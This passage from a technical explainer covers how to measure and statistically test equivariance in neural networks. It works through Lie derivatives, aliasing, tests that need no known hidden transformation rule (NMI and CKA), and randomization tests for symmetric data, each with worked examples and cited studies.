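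In the sign-change example, suppose the tester draws two transformations at random, with repeats allowed. Half the time they are the same and the measured variance is 0. Otherwise it is 0.04. The average is 0.02, half of the true value, and multiplying by 2/(2 − 1) corrects it. The loss of the sample mean is biased upward, averaging 0.27 instead of 0.25, because the sample mean itself varies. The two biases cancel in the total, since 0.27 + 0.02 = 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. No correction is needed if the tester runs every member of a finite group once.

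A few samples are enough if the model's output varies smoothly with the transformation. Shen and colleagues tested this on a Proteína model early in training, when asymmetry accounted for 4% of its loss. With ten random rotations, the standard error of this figure was about 0.15 percentage points. They recommend five to ten rotations for molecular models of this kind. Domina and colleagues instead use a fixed grid of rotations, chosen so that the averages are exact for outputs without very fine angular detail. Both approaches can miss errors that occur only in a narrow range of orientations, because the tester may not try any of them.

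### Small outputs can look symmetric

A model that always predicts zero is perfectly equivariant under rotation, and a model that predicts almost zero has almost no equivariance error. This often matters early in training. Domina and colleagues tracked PET, a model that predicts energies, forces and stresses in molecules and materials. Its equivariance error for stress rose above its initial value during training. The untrained model had predicted stresses close to zero, so its low error did not mean that it had learned anything about rotation.

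A model's equivariance error can fall even when the model fails to learn its task. When Domina and colleagues trained PET on a component of electron density with very fine angular detail (degree 8), its prediction error stayed flat for 2,000 passes through the data, while its equivariance error fell because the model was shrinking its predictions towards zero. They detected this by dividing the size of the predictions by the size of the targets. The ratio went towards zero for the failed model, but settled around 1 for versions that received more detailed angular information and learned the task.

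The share of the loss does not reveal this problem. If the function in the example shrinks to a tenth of its size, its back-transformed predictions are 0.12 and 0.08. The equivariance error falls from 0.04 to 0.0004, while the loss of the group-averaged prediction rises to (0.1 − 1.5)² = 1.96, so asymmetry now accounts for only 0.02% of the loss. Dividing V by the mean squared output gives about 4% both before and after the shrinkage, but this ratio is unreliable when the outputs are practically zero. The equivariance error is best reported together with the accuracy and the size of the outputs.

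### The response to a tiny transformation

The measures so far use transformations of any size. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, look at what happens when the transformation becomes vanishingly small. Let gₜ be a transformation of size t, such as a rotation by the angle t. The *Lie derivative* is the rate at which the back-transformed prediction starts to change:

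Lf(x) = d/dt [ρ(gₜ)⁻¹f(gₜx)] at t = 0.

For an equivariant function, the expression in brackets does not depend on t, so the derivative is zero. The *local equivariance error* is the squared length of Lf(x), divided by the number of outputs and averaged over the inputs. The automatic differentiation used in training can also compute this derivative, so the tester doesn't have to choose a range of angles or shifts. For images, the tester still has to choose how to compute values between pixels and how to fill the edges.

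Suppose a function of points in the plane, f(a, b) = a² + 1.2b², should be invariant under rotation. Its Lie derivative is 0.4ab, so at the point (1, 1) the output changes at a rate of 0.4 per radian. At (1, 0) the derivative is zero, even though a quarter turn changes the output from 1 to 1.2. Testers therefore need to average over many inputs, because a zero derivative at one input doesn't show that the function is invariant.

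If the derivative is zero for all inputs and in every direction the group allows, the function is equivariant under every transformation that small steps can reach. This includes all rotations, but not reflections or the sign change in the earlier example. In practice the measured value is never exactly zero, and a small local error does not rule out a large change after a large transformation. Gruver and colleagues also tested their image models with shifts of up to ten pixels and found similar trends.

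The main advantage of the Lie derivative is that it splits up by layer. If a network applies h first and then f, the chain rule of calculus gives

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + J·(Lh)(x),

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f at h(x). The error of the whole is the error that f introduces plus the error that h introduces, after f has amplified or reduced it. Repeating this step gives one contribution for each layer, all measured at the network's final output. Some contributions may cancel, so the sum of their sizes can be larger than the total error.

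Without the chain rule, comparing layers is harder. A tester can shift the input of each layer by a fraction of a pixel and measure the pairwise error, but the number of values N differs between layers. Gruver and colleagues found that dividing by N and dividing by √N led to radically different conclusions about which layers caused the error. *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (2025) adapts the Lie derivative measure to test whether a network's behaviour is independent of the sampling frequency of its input signal.

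### Why shift-equivariant networks fail the test

Gruver and colleagues found that convolutional networks have errors under shifts, even though convolution itself commutes with shifts. They found that much of the error comes from striding and pointwise nonlinearities, two common operations that cause aliasing.

*Striding* means keeping only some positions, such as every second pixel, to make the next layer smaller. For example, a row of pixels might have the values 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. Keeping every second value gives 1, 1, 1, 1. If the row is shifted by one pixel so that it starts with −1, the same operation gives −1, −1, −1, −1. The fine pattern becomes a uniform area whose brightness depends on where the pattern started, so no shift turns one result into the other.

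In general, a row of M pixels can represent waves with up to M/2 cycles. Keeping half of the pixels lowers the limit to M/4, and any finer wave then looks like a coarser one. It also moves incorrectly when the image shifts. The same effect makes the spokes of a wheel seem to turn backwards in a film. For a row of pixels and shifts at speed v, Gruver and colleagues prove that aliasing contributes a squared error of

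(2πv)² × sum over n of Hₙ²(n′ − n)²,

where Hₙ is the strength of the wave with n cycles and n′ is the number of cycles it appears to have after sampling. Waves below the limit have n′ = n and contribute nothing. The error is large when the signal contains strong detail that the coarser grid badly misrepresents.

*Pointwise nonlinearities* such as ReLU cause a less obvious problem. ReLU treats each pixel separately, so it commutes exactly with whole-pixel shifts. But it puts sharp corners into smooth waves, which adds detail that may be too fine for the grid. For example, shifting the earlier row 1, −1, 1, −1 by half a pixel gives all zeros, because each new value lies halfway between 1 and −1, and ReLU leaves the zeros unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives 1, 0, 1, 0, and the half-pixel shift then gives 0.5 everywhere. The two orders give different results, but a test with only whole-pixel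 shifts would find no error.

Half-pixel shifts matter because a camera's pixels are not aligned with the objects in front of it. If a cup moves slightly on a table, its image usually moves by a fraction of a pixel.

### What the measurements found

In 2022, Gruver and colleagues applied the Lie derivative to 410 image classifiers, including convolutional networks and *vision transformers*, which split an image into patches and exchange information between all of them. Although vision transformers have little built-in shift equivariance, the researchers found no significant difference in equivariance between the two families among models with similar accuracy, and some transformers were more equivariant than convolutional networks. More accurate models generally had smaller errors under shifts, rotations and shearing.

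The breakdown by layer helps to explain this. In the vision transformers, the first step contributed most to the error. This step turns patches into lists of features and is a convolution with a large stride. The rest of the error was spread over the other nonlinear layers. In ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, each type of layer contributed almost the same share of the error under rotation and scaling as under shifts. This suggests a common cause, and aliasing is plausible because it affects all three transformations.

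Architecture also mattered less than one might expect. Blur-Pool, a filter that removes fine detail before striding, reduced the error of ResNet-50, but larger models, more data and better training methods, including some with no obvious connection to shifts, could reduce it further. Both families were still less equivariant on test images than on training images, and least equivariant on unfamiliar medical images.

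The link between accuracy and equivariance may be partly an effect of confidence. Gruver and colleagues measured changes in the predicted probabilities, which hardly move when a model is very confident. With two classes, the same small change in the model's internal score moves a probability of 0.5 about 25 times as much as a probability of 0.99. Accurate models are often more confident, so they could have lower equivariance errors even if their internal scores changed just as much.

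*Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) tests individual normalization layers, which rescale the features inside a network, using feature maps from ResNet-18 and the ImageNet collection. Batch normalization and instance normalization had low errors under both whole-pixel shifts and continuous translations. Layer normalization across the channels of each pixel had a low error under whole-pixel shifts but a high one under continuous translations, like ReLU in the example above. Layer normalization over the whole image and all channels together failed both tests.

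Striding can also break rotation equivariance, even for quarter turns, which need no interpolation. Edixhoven and colleagues studied this effect in networks built with the group convolution described in the previous section. For example, a layer that outputs the larger value in each successive pair of pixels reduces the row 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 to 5, 3 and drops the last pixel. After a half turn the row is 4, 3, 2, 1, 5, and the layer outputs 4, 2 instead of the 3, 5 that equivariance requires, because it now drops a different pixel.

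For a square input with i pixels per side, a window of k pixels and a stride of s, they show that the layer treats all four orientations alike only if i − k is divisible by s. With k = 3 and s = 2, an input of 33 pixels meets this condition because 30 is even, but an input of 32 pixels does not because 29 is odd. They trained a small group-convolutional network to tell an image from a rotated copy, which should be impossible for a rotation-invariant network. It succeeded with 32 pixels but failed with 33.

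Networks also use this loophole when the task doesn't directly reward it. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, the pairwise error of the last stage dropped at first, then rose above its value before training. The last stage also became less equivariant on images of tissue samples, where orientation should carry no information. The pairwise error depends on the scale of the features, so growing features could explain some of this rise.

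Accuracy does not have this weakness, and it shows a large effect. The table gives the percentage of images each network classified correctly, first in their usual orientation and then averaged over all four quarter turns. None of the networks had trained on turned images.

| Images | Network | Usual orientation | All four orientations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | conventional | 93.20 | 52.68 |
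| CIFAR-10 | group convolution, inexact | 94.80 | 79.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | group convolution, exact | 93.41 | 93.41 |
| ImageNet | conventional | 70.00 | 48.10 |
| ImageNet | group convolution, inexact | 72.48 | 60.01 |
| ImageNet | group convolution, exact | 72.55 | 72.55 |

The inexact networks were as accurate as the exact ones on upright ImageNet images and slightly more accurate on upright CIFAR-10 images, so the problem would not have shown up in an ordinary accuracy test. Edixhoven and colleagues only had to change the size of a network's input images to make the network exact.

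## How can a hidden layer be tested when its transformation rule is unknown?

The measures in the previous section compare f(gx) with ρ(g)f(x), so the tester has to know ρ. For a model's final output, such as a predicted force or energy, the task usually determines ρ. But nobody specifies how an ordinary network's hidden activations should change when the input is rotated, and training may produce any rule that works, or none.

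A tester who guesses the wrong transformation rule can mistake an equivariant layer for a faulty one. In the earlier example, the network's first layer triples the first entry of a list, and its second layer divides that entry by three and adds everything up. For lists of two entries, the first layer sends (a, b) to (3a, b). A tester who expects the outputs to swap when the inputs swap will record a failure, because (b, a) gives (3b, a) instead of (b, 3a). But swapping the inputs always changes the layer's outputs from (u, v) to (3v, u/3), and applying this rule twice restores (u, v). The second layer computes u/3 + v, which is the same for both pairs. Under this rule, the first layer is equivariant and the second is invariant.

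In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) show the same problem in trained networks. They applied the Lie derivative, with an assumed transformation rule for the features, to networks that process sets of points. A network with built-in rotation equivariance scored worst, and an untrained network whose features barely changed with the input scored best. Kvinge and colleagues had already called for a test that does not require the user to specify the hidden rule.

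### When a hidden rule exists

Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, shows that a layer has a transformation rule if and only if inputs that share an output still share one after the transformation. The weighted sum 3a + b + c fails this condition when the first two entries are swapped, because (1, 4, 2) and (2, 1, 2) both give 9 before the swap but give 15 and 7 after it. When a layer f meets the condition for every transformation g, the rule ρ(g) can be defined as the map that sends f(x) to f(gx). These maps compose as the transformations do, without any further assumption, because ρ(h)ρ(g)f(x) = ρ(h)f(gx) = f(hgx).

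A layer can therefore discard information and still be equivariant. Summing a list loses almost all the information in it, but reordering the list never makes the lost details affect the sum. A layer that keeps only the first entry is not equivariant, because swapping the first two entries moves the discarded second entry into first place.

Sun checked the condition on four pretrained image networks. He took the 1% of image pairs that were most alike according to a fixed readout of the network, and changed the hue of both images. Between 25% and 46% of the pairs stayed that close, compared with 1% expected by chance. When he blurred the images instead, 58% to 82% stayed that close, which makes sense because blurring tends to make images more alike. The condition therefore holds only roughly, although a rule that stretches distances could also push some pairs over the threshold.

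### Fitting the rule from data

An early approach was to estimate the rule. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, recorded a layer's features φ(x) for many images, and its features φ(gx) for the transformed images. They then fitted a single linear map to predict the second from the first:

φ(gx) ≈ Aφ(x) + b.

The rule that maps an image's features to those of its transformed version should be simple, because the mere existence of a rule can mean very little. If a layer loses no information, one can reconstruct the image from its features, transform the image and run the layer again. These steps give a valid rule for every invertible layer, however badly the layer scrambles the image.

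Even a linear map can have too many coefficients to estimate reliably. For an older, hand-designed description of the edges in an image, the map had about a million, and ordinary least squares overfitted badly. Restricting each output to only five inputs worked much better and recovered the exact rule for a half turn, which only reorders the features.

Lenc and Vedaldi studied AlexNet, an early convolutional network. They gave it transformed images, applied a fitted linear map after one of the layers to undo the transformation, and let the remaining layers classify the result. AlexNet misclassified 43% of ordinary images and 75% of images turned by 90°. The error on turned images was 44% with the map after the first convolutional layer and 53% with it after the fifth, so a linear rule describes the early layers better than the later ones.

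They chose these maps to minimize classification errors. From the third layer on, maps fitted to the features themselves predicted the features more accurately but led to more classification errors. In a more extreme case, Sun found that a random rotation of the feature space scored better than a correctly fitted map on a geometric measure but ruined the downstream results. A fitted map therefore needs to be tested by running its output through the rest of the network.

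A poor fit is hard to interpret too. Sun splits the error of the best fit into a part due to information the layer has lost and a part due to the limited family of maps. For example, if a transformation changes a feature's value from u to u³, no information is lost, but no straight line predicts one value exactly from the other. Schlesinger and colleagues built an exactly equivariant set of features that included squared terms, and the best linear fit still had an error of about 0.7, on a scale where shuffled data give an error of about 1.

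### Testing whether two sets of features determine each other

Schlesinger and colleagues avoid fitting a map. If a layer is equivariant, its output Y on the original input and its output Y′ on the transformed input determine each other, because ρ(g) turns Y into Y′ and its inverse turns Y′ back into Y. *Mutual information*, I(Y; Y′), measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Dividing it by the average of the two uncertainties, or entropies, H(Y) and H(Y′), gives the normalized version:

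NMI = 2I(Y; Y′) / (H(Y) + H(Y′)).

The measure is 0 if the two outputs are unrelated and 1 exactly when each determines the other. A value below 1 rules out equivariance, whatever the transformation rule is.

They tried this on two image filters, using all 65,536 possible 4 × 4 images of black or white pixels, and reduced the filter outputs to a few values. The Sobel filter responds to changes in brightness from left to right. The Laplacian filter compares each pixel with its neighbours in all four directions.

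| Rotation | NMI, Sobel | NMI, Laplacian |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.195 | 1.000 |
| 180° | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 270° | 0.195 | 1.000 |

After the image is rotated a quarter turn, the Sobel filter responds to changes that originally ran from top to bottom, which cannot be determined from its original output. After a half turn, a step from dark to light becomes a step from light to dark, so the output changes sign as well as moving to the opposite side of the image. A test based on movement alone would give a large error, but the mutual information is still at its maximum because a change of sign is reversible.

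A score of 1 does not prove equivariance, however. Suppose a tester applies the weighted sum 3a + b + c to only two lists, (1, 4, 2) and (5, 0, 0). The outputs are 9 and 15 before the first two entries are exchanged, and 15 and 5 after. Each output determines its partner, so the NMI is 1. The tester would need another list, such as (2, 1, 2), to discover that no rule exists, because its output is also 9 before the exchange but 7 after it. Even if the test covered every input, a score of 1 would show only that some rule exists, and that rule could be very complicated or wrong for the task.

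Large layers make this problem worse. If every input has its own distinct output, any pairing of outputs is one-to-one. When Schlesinger and colleagues shuffled the pairs at random, the unfiltered 4 × 4 images still got a perfect score. The features of a real network are continuous and almost never repeat exactly, so their raw score is uninformative.

### Comparing patterns of similarity

For real networks they use *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares the similarities between inputs. The tester runs the layer on a set of inputs and makes a table K of the dot products between the features of every pair. The transformed inputs give a second table, K′. After centring both tables by subtracting their row and column averages, the tester computes the cosine of the angle between them:

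CKA = ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖).

CKA is 1 if the tables of dot products are proportional. Rotating or reflecting the feature space, reordering the features, or changing their signs leaves every dot product unchanged. Such transformations are called orthogonal. If the hidden rule is orthogonal, an equivariant layer has a CKA of 1, so a lower value rules out equivariance.

CKA gave a sensible ranking of the point-set networks for which the Lie derivative had given misleading results. It fell short of 1 by 0.000 for the network with built-in equivariance, 0.009 for an ordinary network trained with augmentation, 0.042 for one trained without it, and 0.460 for the untrained network. Schlesinger and colleagues also compared ordinary networks with and without augmentation on image recognition, image colouring, fluid flow and material stress. Augmentation raised the CKA of the final layer on most tasks,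 but not on colouring.

CKA can be low for an equivariant layer if the hidden rule is not orthogonal. For example, the layer that sends (a, b) to (3a, b) is exactly equivariant under the exchange of a and b, but its CKA under that exchange is 18/82, or about 0.22, on the four inputs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first output is three times as large as the second, so it dominates the dot products, and the exchange changes which input it depends on. Rescaling that output would fix this. For rotations and other compact groups, some change of coordinates always makes a linear rule orthogonal, but training may not produce those coordinates. Relabelling the outputs of a filter, which loses no information, also lowered CKA towards its value for shuffled data.

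CKA can also err in the opposite direction, by missing aliasing errors that matter for precise predictions. Schlesinger and colleagues rotated images by about 115° and used the correct, known rule to measure the relative equivariance error of a rotation-equivariant layer. The error was 0.134, because this rotation does not map the pixel grid onto itself. Discarding some positions in the feature map raised it to 0.217, and blurring first limited it to 0.153. CKA was about 0.999 in all three cases, because the damage changed every feature slightly but left the similarities between images almost intact.

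### Splitting a layer's activity by type of symmetry

Domina and colleagues measure what kinds of symmetry a layer's activity contains, which also requires no hidden rule. They follow the layer's output t over the orbit of an input, and split its average squared size into one part for each irreducible representation α. They call these parts *character projections*:

B_α = d_α² × average over g of ‖average over h of χ_α(h⁻¹) t(hgx)‖².

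Here d_α is the dimension of the representation, and its *character* χ_α(h) is the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix for h. The inner average keeps the part of t that varies over the orbit according to α.

For the sign-change group {+1, −1}, this splits a function into an even part, which stays the same when the input changes sign, and an odd part, which changes sign too. The function x + 0.2x² from the previous section gives 1.2 at x = 1 and −0.8 at x = −1, so the average of their squares is 1.04. At x = 1, the even part is half the sum of the two values, 0.2, and the odd part is half their difference, 1.0. The squares of these parts, 0.04 and 1.00, add up to 1.04. If the output should be odd, the unwanted 0.04 is the equivariance error calculated earlier.

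The projections describe a layer but do not show whether it is equivariant, because every layer can be decomposed this way. Even a layer whose output has only the right type of activity may not be equivariant. For example, a function that doubles the vertical component of an arrow has purely degree-1 activity but does not commute with rotation.

In the molecular model PET, the input features contained only degrees 0 and 1. Later operations created higher degrees, as well as types that behave differently under mirror reflection. The layer before the output contained a mixture of these, and the final linear step filtered out most of what was not needed for the prediction. By refitting this step after training, with a penalty on asymmetry, Domina and colleagues could halve the equivariance error for stress while increasing the prediction error by less than 1%.

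The projections can also explain slow learning. PET had to learn to compute, from the atom positions in a small molecule, a quantity that stays the same when the molecule is rotated but changes sign when it is mirrored. For about 120 passes through the data it made no progress, and its layers contained almost no activity of the required type. Then this activity appeared in several layers, and the prediction error began to fall steeply.

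Such patterns do not always come from training. Sun analysed changes of hue in a similar way, with each irreducible type corresponding to a number of cycles around the colour circle. In pretrained image networks, 84% to 88% of the variation was in patterns with one or two cycles. But when a single protocol was used to compare an untrained network with a trained one, the shares were 98% and 87% respectively, so the input and the architecture already accounted for much of the pattern.

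### Must an equivariant network have equivariant layers?

A network can be equivariant even if one of its layers has no transformation rule. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) gives a small example. The first layer keeps only the first of two inputs, and the second multiplies the result by zero. The network always returns 0, so it is invariant under swapping the inputs, but its first layer has no transformation rule. Setting the first layer's weights to zero as well would make both layers equivariant without changing the function. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether some choice of weights computes the same function with equivariant layers.

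Suppose the network f(x) = W₃σ(W₂σ(W₁x)) is exactly equivariant, with known rules ρ_in and ρ_out for its inputs and outputs, where σ is a function such as tanh that acts on each neuron separately. Replacing W₁ with W₁ρ_in(g) and W₃ with ρ_out(g)⁻¹W₃ gives a network that computes ρ_out(g)⁻¹f(ρ_in(g)x). This equals f(x) because f is equivariant, so both sets of weights give the same function.

Now assume that the weights are *identifiable*, meaning that two sets of weights can give the same function only if they differ by a harmless change. Renumbering the neurons of a hidden layer is one such change, and with tanh so is reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. There must then be matrices P₁ and P₂ of this kind, with

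W₁ρ_in(g) = P₁W₁, W₂P₁ = P₂W₂ and W₃P₂ = ρ_out(g)W₃.

These are the equivariance conditions for the three layers, and P₁ and P₂ are the hidden rules.

Mathematicians have proved identifiability for tanh networks and some others, after redundant neurons are removed, but they have only partial results for deep ReLU networks. One obstacle is that ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, so a pair of neurons can pass a value through unchanged. Identifiability also remains unproven for deep networks with standard attention, and the argument above does not cover connections that skip layers. Bökman and Kahl proved that if a two-layer ReLU network with invertible weight matrices is equivariant, then so are its layers, and the hidden rule reorders the neurons and multiplies each by a positive number, as when (u, v) became (3v, u/3).

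Kvinge and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they trained conventional networks on rotated digits, the final features and predictions became more invariant, but the blocks of layers never became more equivariant. They concluded that augmentation produces invariance by some other mechanism, mostly in the final layers.

Their measurement assumed a specific hidden rule, in which rotating the image rotates each feature map but keeps the maps in the same order. Networks with built-in rotation equivariance usually reorder the maps as well, and the researchers accounted for reordering only in those networks. In a preliminary check, they looked for AlexNet filters that were rotated copies of one another and found no sign that augmentation created them. But they could not compare all possible pairings and did not rule out a hidden rule that includes reordering.

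The theorem also requires exact equivariance on all inputs, whereas augmentation produces approximate invariance on the training data and similar images. The proof does not extend to the approximate case because two networks that compute nearly the same function can have very different weights. Bökman and Kahl describe how a network could be invariant on its data without equivariant layers. If every image contains an important feature in both orientations, the network only needs to detect one orientation.

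They also tested how close the layers of real networks are to being equivariant when the hidden rule may reorder the feature maps. They mirrored all the filters of a trained network, renumbered the maps to match the original as closely as possible, and averaged the two sets of weights. If the layers are equivariant under mirroring and the matching is correct, the two sets are identical, so averaging changes nothing. The table shows the average results for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The invariance error is the difference between the outputs for an image and its mirror image, relative to the size of the outputs.

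| Network | Invariance error | Relative loss of accuracy after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| trained without mirrored images | 0.410 | 5.0% |
| trained with mirrored images | 0.282 | 4.0% |
| trained with mirrored images and a penalty for unequal outputs | 0.063 | 0.2% |
| built-in mirror equivariance | 0.000 | 0.1% |

Augmentation alone made only a small difference. The network that was almost exactly invariant also had nearly equivariant layers, as expected if something like the theorem holds for ReLU networks. This supports the view that Kvinge and colleagues' finding depends on the rule they assumed and on their networks' limited invariance, although mirroring is a much simpler symmetry than rotation by multiples of 45°.

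The pattern was less clear in larger networks trained on ImageNet. One network trained with labels had an invariance error of 0.228 and lost 3.8% of its accuracy after averaging. Another, trained without labels using a method called DINO, had a lower invariance error of 0.169 but lost 16.6%. Imperfect matching of feature maps may explain part of this loss. If it does not explain the rest, DINO's approximate invariance must come from something other than equivariant layers with reordered maps.

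## What can a finite number of checks establish?

The measurements in the last two sections used a limited number of inputs and transformations. How far such results reach depends on which of three claims the tester wants to make:

- **Symmetry for every input.** The equation f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x) holds for all x and g, including inputs that nobody will ever collect.
- **Symmetry on average.** The equation holds, at least approximately, for inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Kvinge and colleagues prove that if the average equivariance error of a continuous component is exactly zero, the component is equivariant with probability 1 on inputs from that distribution. It may do anything on inputs that the distribution never produces.
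- **Symmetry of the data.** Every version of an input is equally likely to occur. Street photographs lack this symmetry under rotation, because almost all of them are upright.

Whether a component has a symmetry does not depend on whether its input data has that symmetry. For example, the plain sum is invariant under reordering even if every list it receives is already sorted, while 3a + b + c is not, even if its lists arrive in random order.

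### A few transformations can stand for a whole group

Many groups have a small set of *generators*, whose combinations and inverses produce all the other members. For example, swaps of neighbouring entries generate all reorderings of a list, so a test on a twenty-entry list can use 19 swaps in place of about 2 × 10¹⁸ reorderings.

Suppose a component is exactly equivariant under two generators s and t, for every input. Then

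f(stx) = ρ(s)f(tx) = ρ(s)ρ(t)f(x),

so it is also equivariant under their combination, and the same step extends this to any number of generators. Inverses follow too, because putting s⁻¹x into the rule for s gives f(x) = ρ(s)f(s⁻¹x).

The first step applies the rule for s to the input tx, so the rule must hold at tx, not just at x. For example, swapping two neighbours in (1, 4, 2) gives either (4, 1, 2) or (1, 2, 4). A component that returns the same value for these three lists may still return something else for the other three orderings.

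Small errors can also add up. If each generator changes the output by at most ε, whatever the input, then applying k generators in a row changes it by at most kε. The same bound holds for equivariance errors if the transformations of the output preserve distances. A component that returns 0.01 times the number of pairs of entries in the wrong order can reach this bound. Swapping two unequal adjacent entries changes its output by exactly 0.01, but reversing a sorted list of twenty different numbers takes 190 such swaps and changes the output by 1.9.

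A larger set of generators gives a better bound. If the tester checks swaps of any two entries, there are 190 generators instead of 19, but every reordering needs at most 19 swaps, so the bound falls from 190ε to 19ε.

Chiu and Bloem-Reddy (2023) point out in *Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry* that no finite set generates an uncountable group, such as the group of all rotations. But in the plane, repeated turns by one radian come arbitrarily close to every angle, so a continuous function that is exactly invariant under a one-radian turn is invariant under all rotations. This argument is of little use if each turn can introduce an error of ε, because the errors can accumulate over the very large number of turns that some angles need.

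### Linear layers allow an exact check

Comparing the matrices WP and PW checks a linear layer W against a generator P for every input. Two reorderings generate all reorderings of n entries: the swap of the first two entries, and the cyclic shift that moves every entry along by one place. Two matrix comparisons therefore show whether W is equivariant under all n! reorderings for all inputs, up to rounding.

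Both comparisons are necessary. For example, the layer

(a, b, c) → (2a + b, 2b + c, 2c + a)

commutes with the cyclic shift. Swapping the first two inputs, however, gives (2b + a, 2a + c, 2c + b), while swapping the first two outputs gives (2b + c, 2a + b, 2c + a).

If every linear layer of a network passes this check of its trained weights, and the functions between the layers are equivariant, the whole network is provably equivariant. Kvinge and colleagues note that there is no such systematic procedure for nonlinear functions in general.

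### What 300 random checks show

For other components, the tester can draw random inputs and transformations and count violations, such as changes in the output above a chosen tolerance. If the true violation rate is p, n independent checks all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 0.049 for p = 0.01 and n = 300. Passing all 300 checks therefore rules out violation rates of 1% or more at 95% confidence, meaning that a component with such a rate would pass them all less than 5% of the time.

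If n independent checks find no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 checks, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million. The bound does not depend on the size of the network or the group. But the checks must be drawn independently from the distribution the claim covers, so three hundred rotations of one photograph support a claim about that photograph only.

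Random checks can easily miss rare violations. A component that fails on one input in 10,000 has a 97% chance of passing all 300 checks, yet would fail about 100 times in a million uses. The bound also gives no protection against an adversary, because an adversary does not choose inputs at random. Suppose a component returns the sum of a list unless the first entry is exactly 0.123456, in which case it returns zero. Random testing will almost certainly miss this failure, but anyone who knows the number can trigger it every time.

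### Testing whether data are symmetric

When the claim is about the data, the tester usually has only a sample from the distribution that produced them. Chiu and Bloem-Reddy treat the check as a statistical hypothesis test. The *null hypothesis* is that the distribution is invariant under a given group, meaning that transforming the data by any member of the group doesn't change how likely they are.

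The test compares the sample with copies in which each data point has its own random transformation applied. A common measure of the difference is the *maximum mean discrepancy*. It uses a similarity score between data points, called a kernel, and compares the average similarity within each sample with the average similarity between the two samples. With a suitable kernel, the discrepancy between two distributions is zero only if they are identical.

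In one version of the test, the tester sets aside one randomly transformed copy of the sample as a reference, then measures the discrepancy between the reference and the original sample, and between the reference and each of, say, 99 further random copies. If the distribution is invariant, the original is statistically just like the copies, so its discrepancy is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 values. The p-value is the share of the 100 values that are at least as large as the original's, including the original's own. If there are no ties, rejecting the null hypothesis when the p-value is at most 0.05 gives a false alarm exactly 5% of the time. This false-alarm rate is the *level* of the test, and it holds for samples of any size.

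*Power* is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false, and it depends on the sample size and the kernel. *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry* (Chiu, Sharp and Bloem-Reddy, 2024) gives an example with points scattered around (1, 0) and then rotated about the origin by random angles. The distribution is invariant only if the angles cover the full circle evenly. With samples of 100 points, the tests rejected less often as the range of angles grew, falling to about 5% for the full circle. A test may therefore fail to reject only because the asymmetry is too small to detect.

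Later work changes the comparison or the hypothesis. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) notes that some data, such as the atomic structures of materials, have no obvious kernel. It trains a small network to tell original data from transformed data, and measures asymmetry by the network's accuracy on new examples. *A bootstrap approach for testing invariance under parameterized group actions* (2026) tests for mirror symmetry when the mirror is unspecified. It rejects symmetry only if it can reject every candidate mirror, so it needs no correction for running many tests. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) averages the kernel over orbits to test whether two samples come from the same distribution once transformations are ignored.

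### Testing the relationship between inputs and outputs

The relationship between inputs X and outputs Y can be symmetric even if the distribution of X is not. The null hypothesis in the 2024 paper is that transforming x transforms the distribution of Y given x in the corresponding way. This hypothesis can also be applied to groups such as the Lorentz group, under which no data distribution can be invariant.

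Chiu and colleagues prove that this hypothesis is equivalent to a statement of conditional independence. But a test that controls false alarms for every conditionally independent distribution is known to have no power against any alternative, so the equivalence alone does not yield a good test. They avoid this problem by holding part of the data fixed and randomizing the rest.

In their example with reorderings, X is a list of random numbers and Y is X plus independent noise, with an extra s added to Y's first entry when the first entry of X is the largest. The relationship is equivariant only if s = 0. With s = 1, the input (4, 1, 2) gives an average output of (5, 1, 2). Swapping the first two entries of the input should give (1, 5, 2), but the actual average is (1, 4, 2), because the first entry is no longer the largest.

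Suppose one observation is x = (4, 1, 2) and y = (5.3, 0.8, 2.1). The test handles it in three steps:

1. It sorts x into (1, 2, 4) and reorders y in the same way, which gives (0.8, 2.1, 5.3).
2. It picks another observation with a similar sorted list, say x′ = (1.1, 3.9, 2.2), and notes how its entries are arranged: smallest, largest, middle.
3. It puts the sorted version of y into this arrangement, which gives (0.8, 5.3, 2.1).

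If the relationship is equivariant, the new list is a plausible output for an input arranged like x′. When s = 1, its second entry tends to be too large. Across the sample, the extra amount appears only in the first entry of the real outputs but can appear in any entry of the randomized ones, and the maximum mean discrepancy can detect this difference.

In simulations with lists of three, four and five entries, power fell rapidly as the lists grew. One likely reason is that the first entry is the largest in a third of lists of three but only a fifth of lists of five. The test's level is only approximate here, because the test estimates from the sample which arrangements go with which sorted lists. When the test can draw from the true distribution, the level is exact, and Chiu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the power that rises with the discrepancy.

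A control experiment makes a failure to reject more informative. In simulated particle collisions, the momentum of one particle should rotate with that of another. With samples of 100 collisions, the tests rejected this relationship at most 0.5% of the time. When the researchers destroyed the relationship by shuffling the second particles between collisions, the tests rejected it 82% to 92% of the time. The tests would therefore probably have detected a violation of that size in the original data.

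The same method can test a trained network if its predictions serve as Y. When a digit classifier trained on rotated images was tested this way, tests on 100 images rejected invariance about 5% of the time after 30 passes through the training data. Exact invariance would give this rate, but so would departures too small for 100 images to reveal. For a deterministic network that the tester can run, one clear violation disproves exact invariance. The statistical test is more useful when outputs are random, or when only recorded inputs and outputs are available.

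### Certifying every angle in a range

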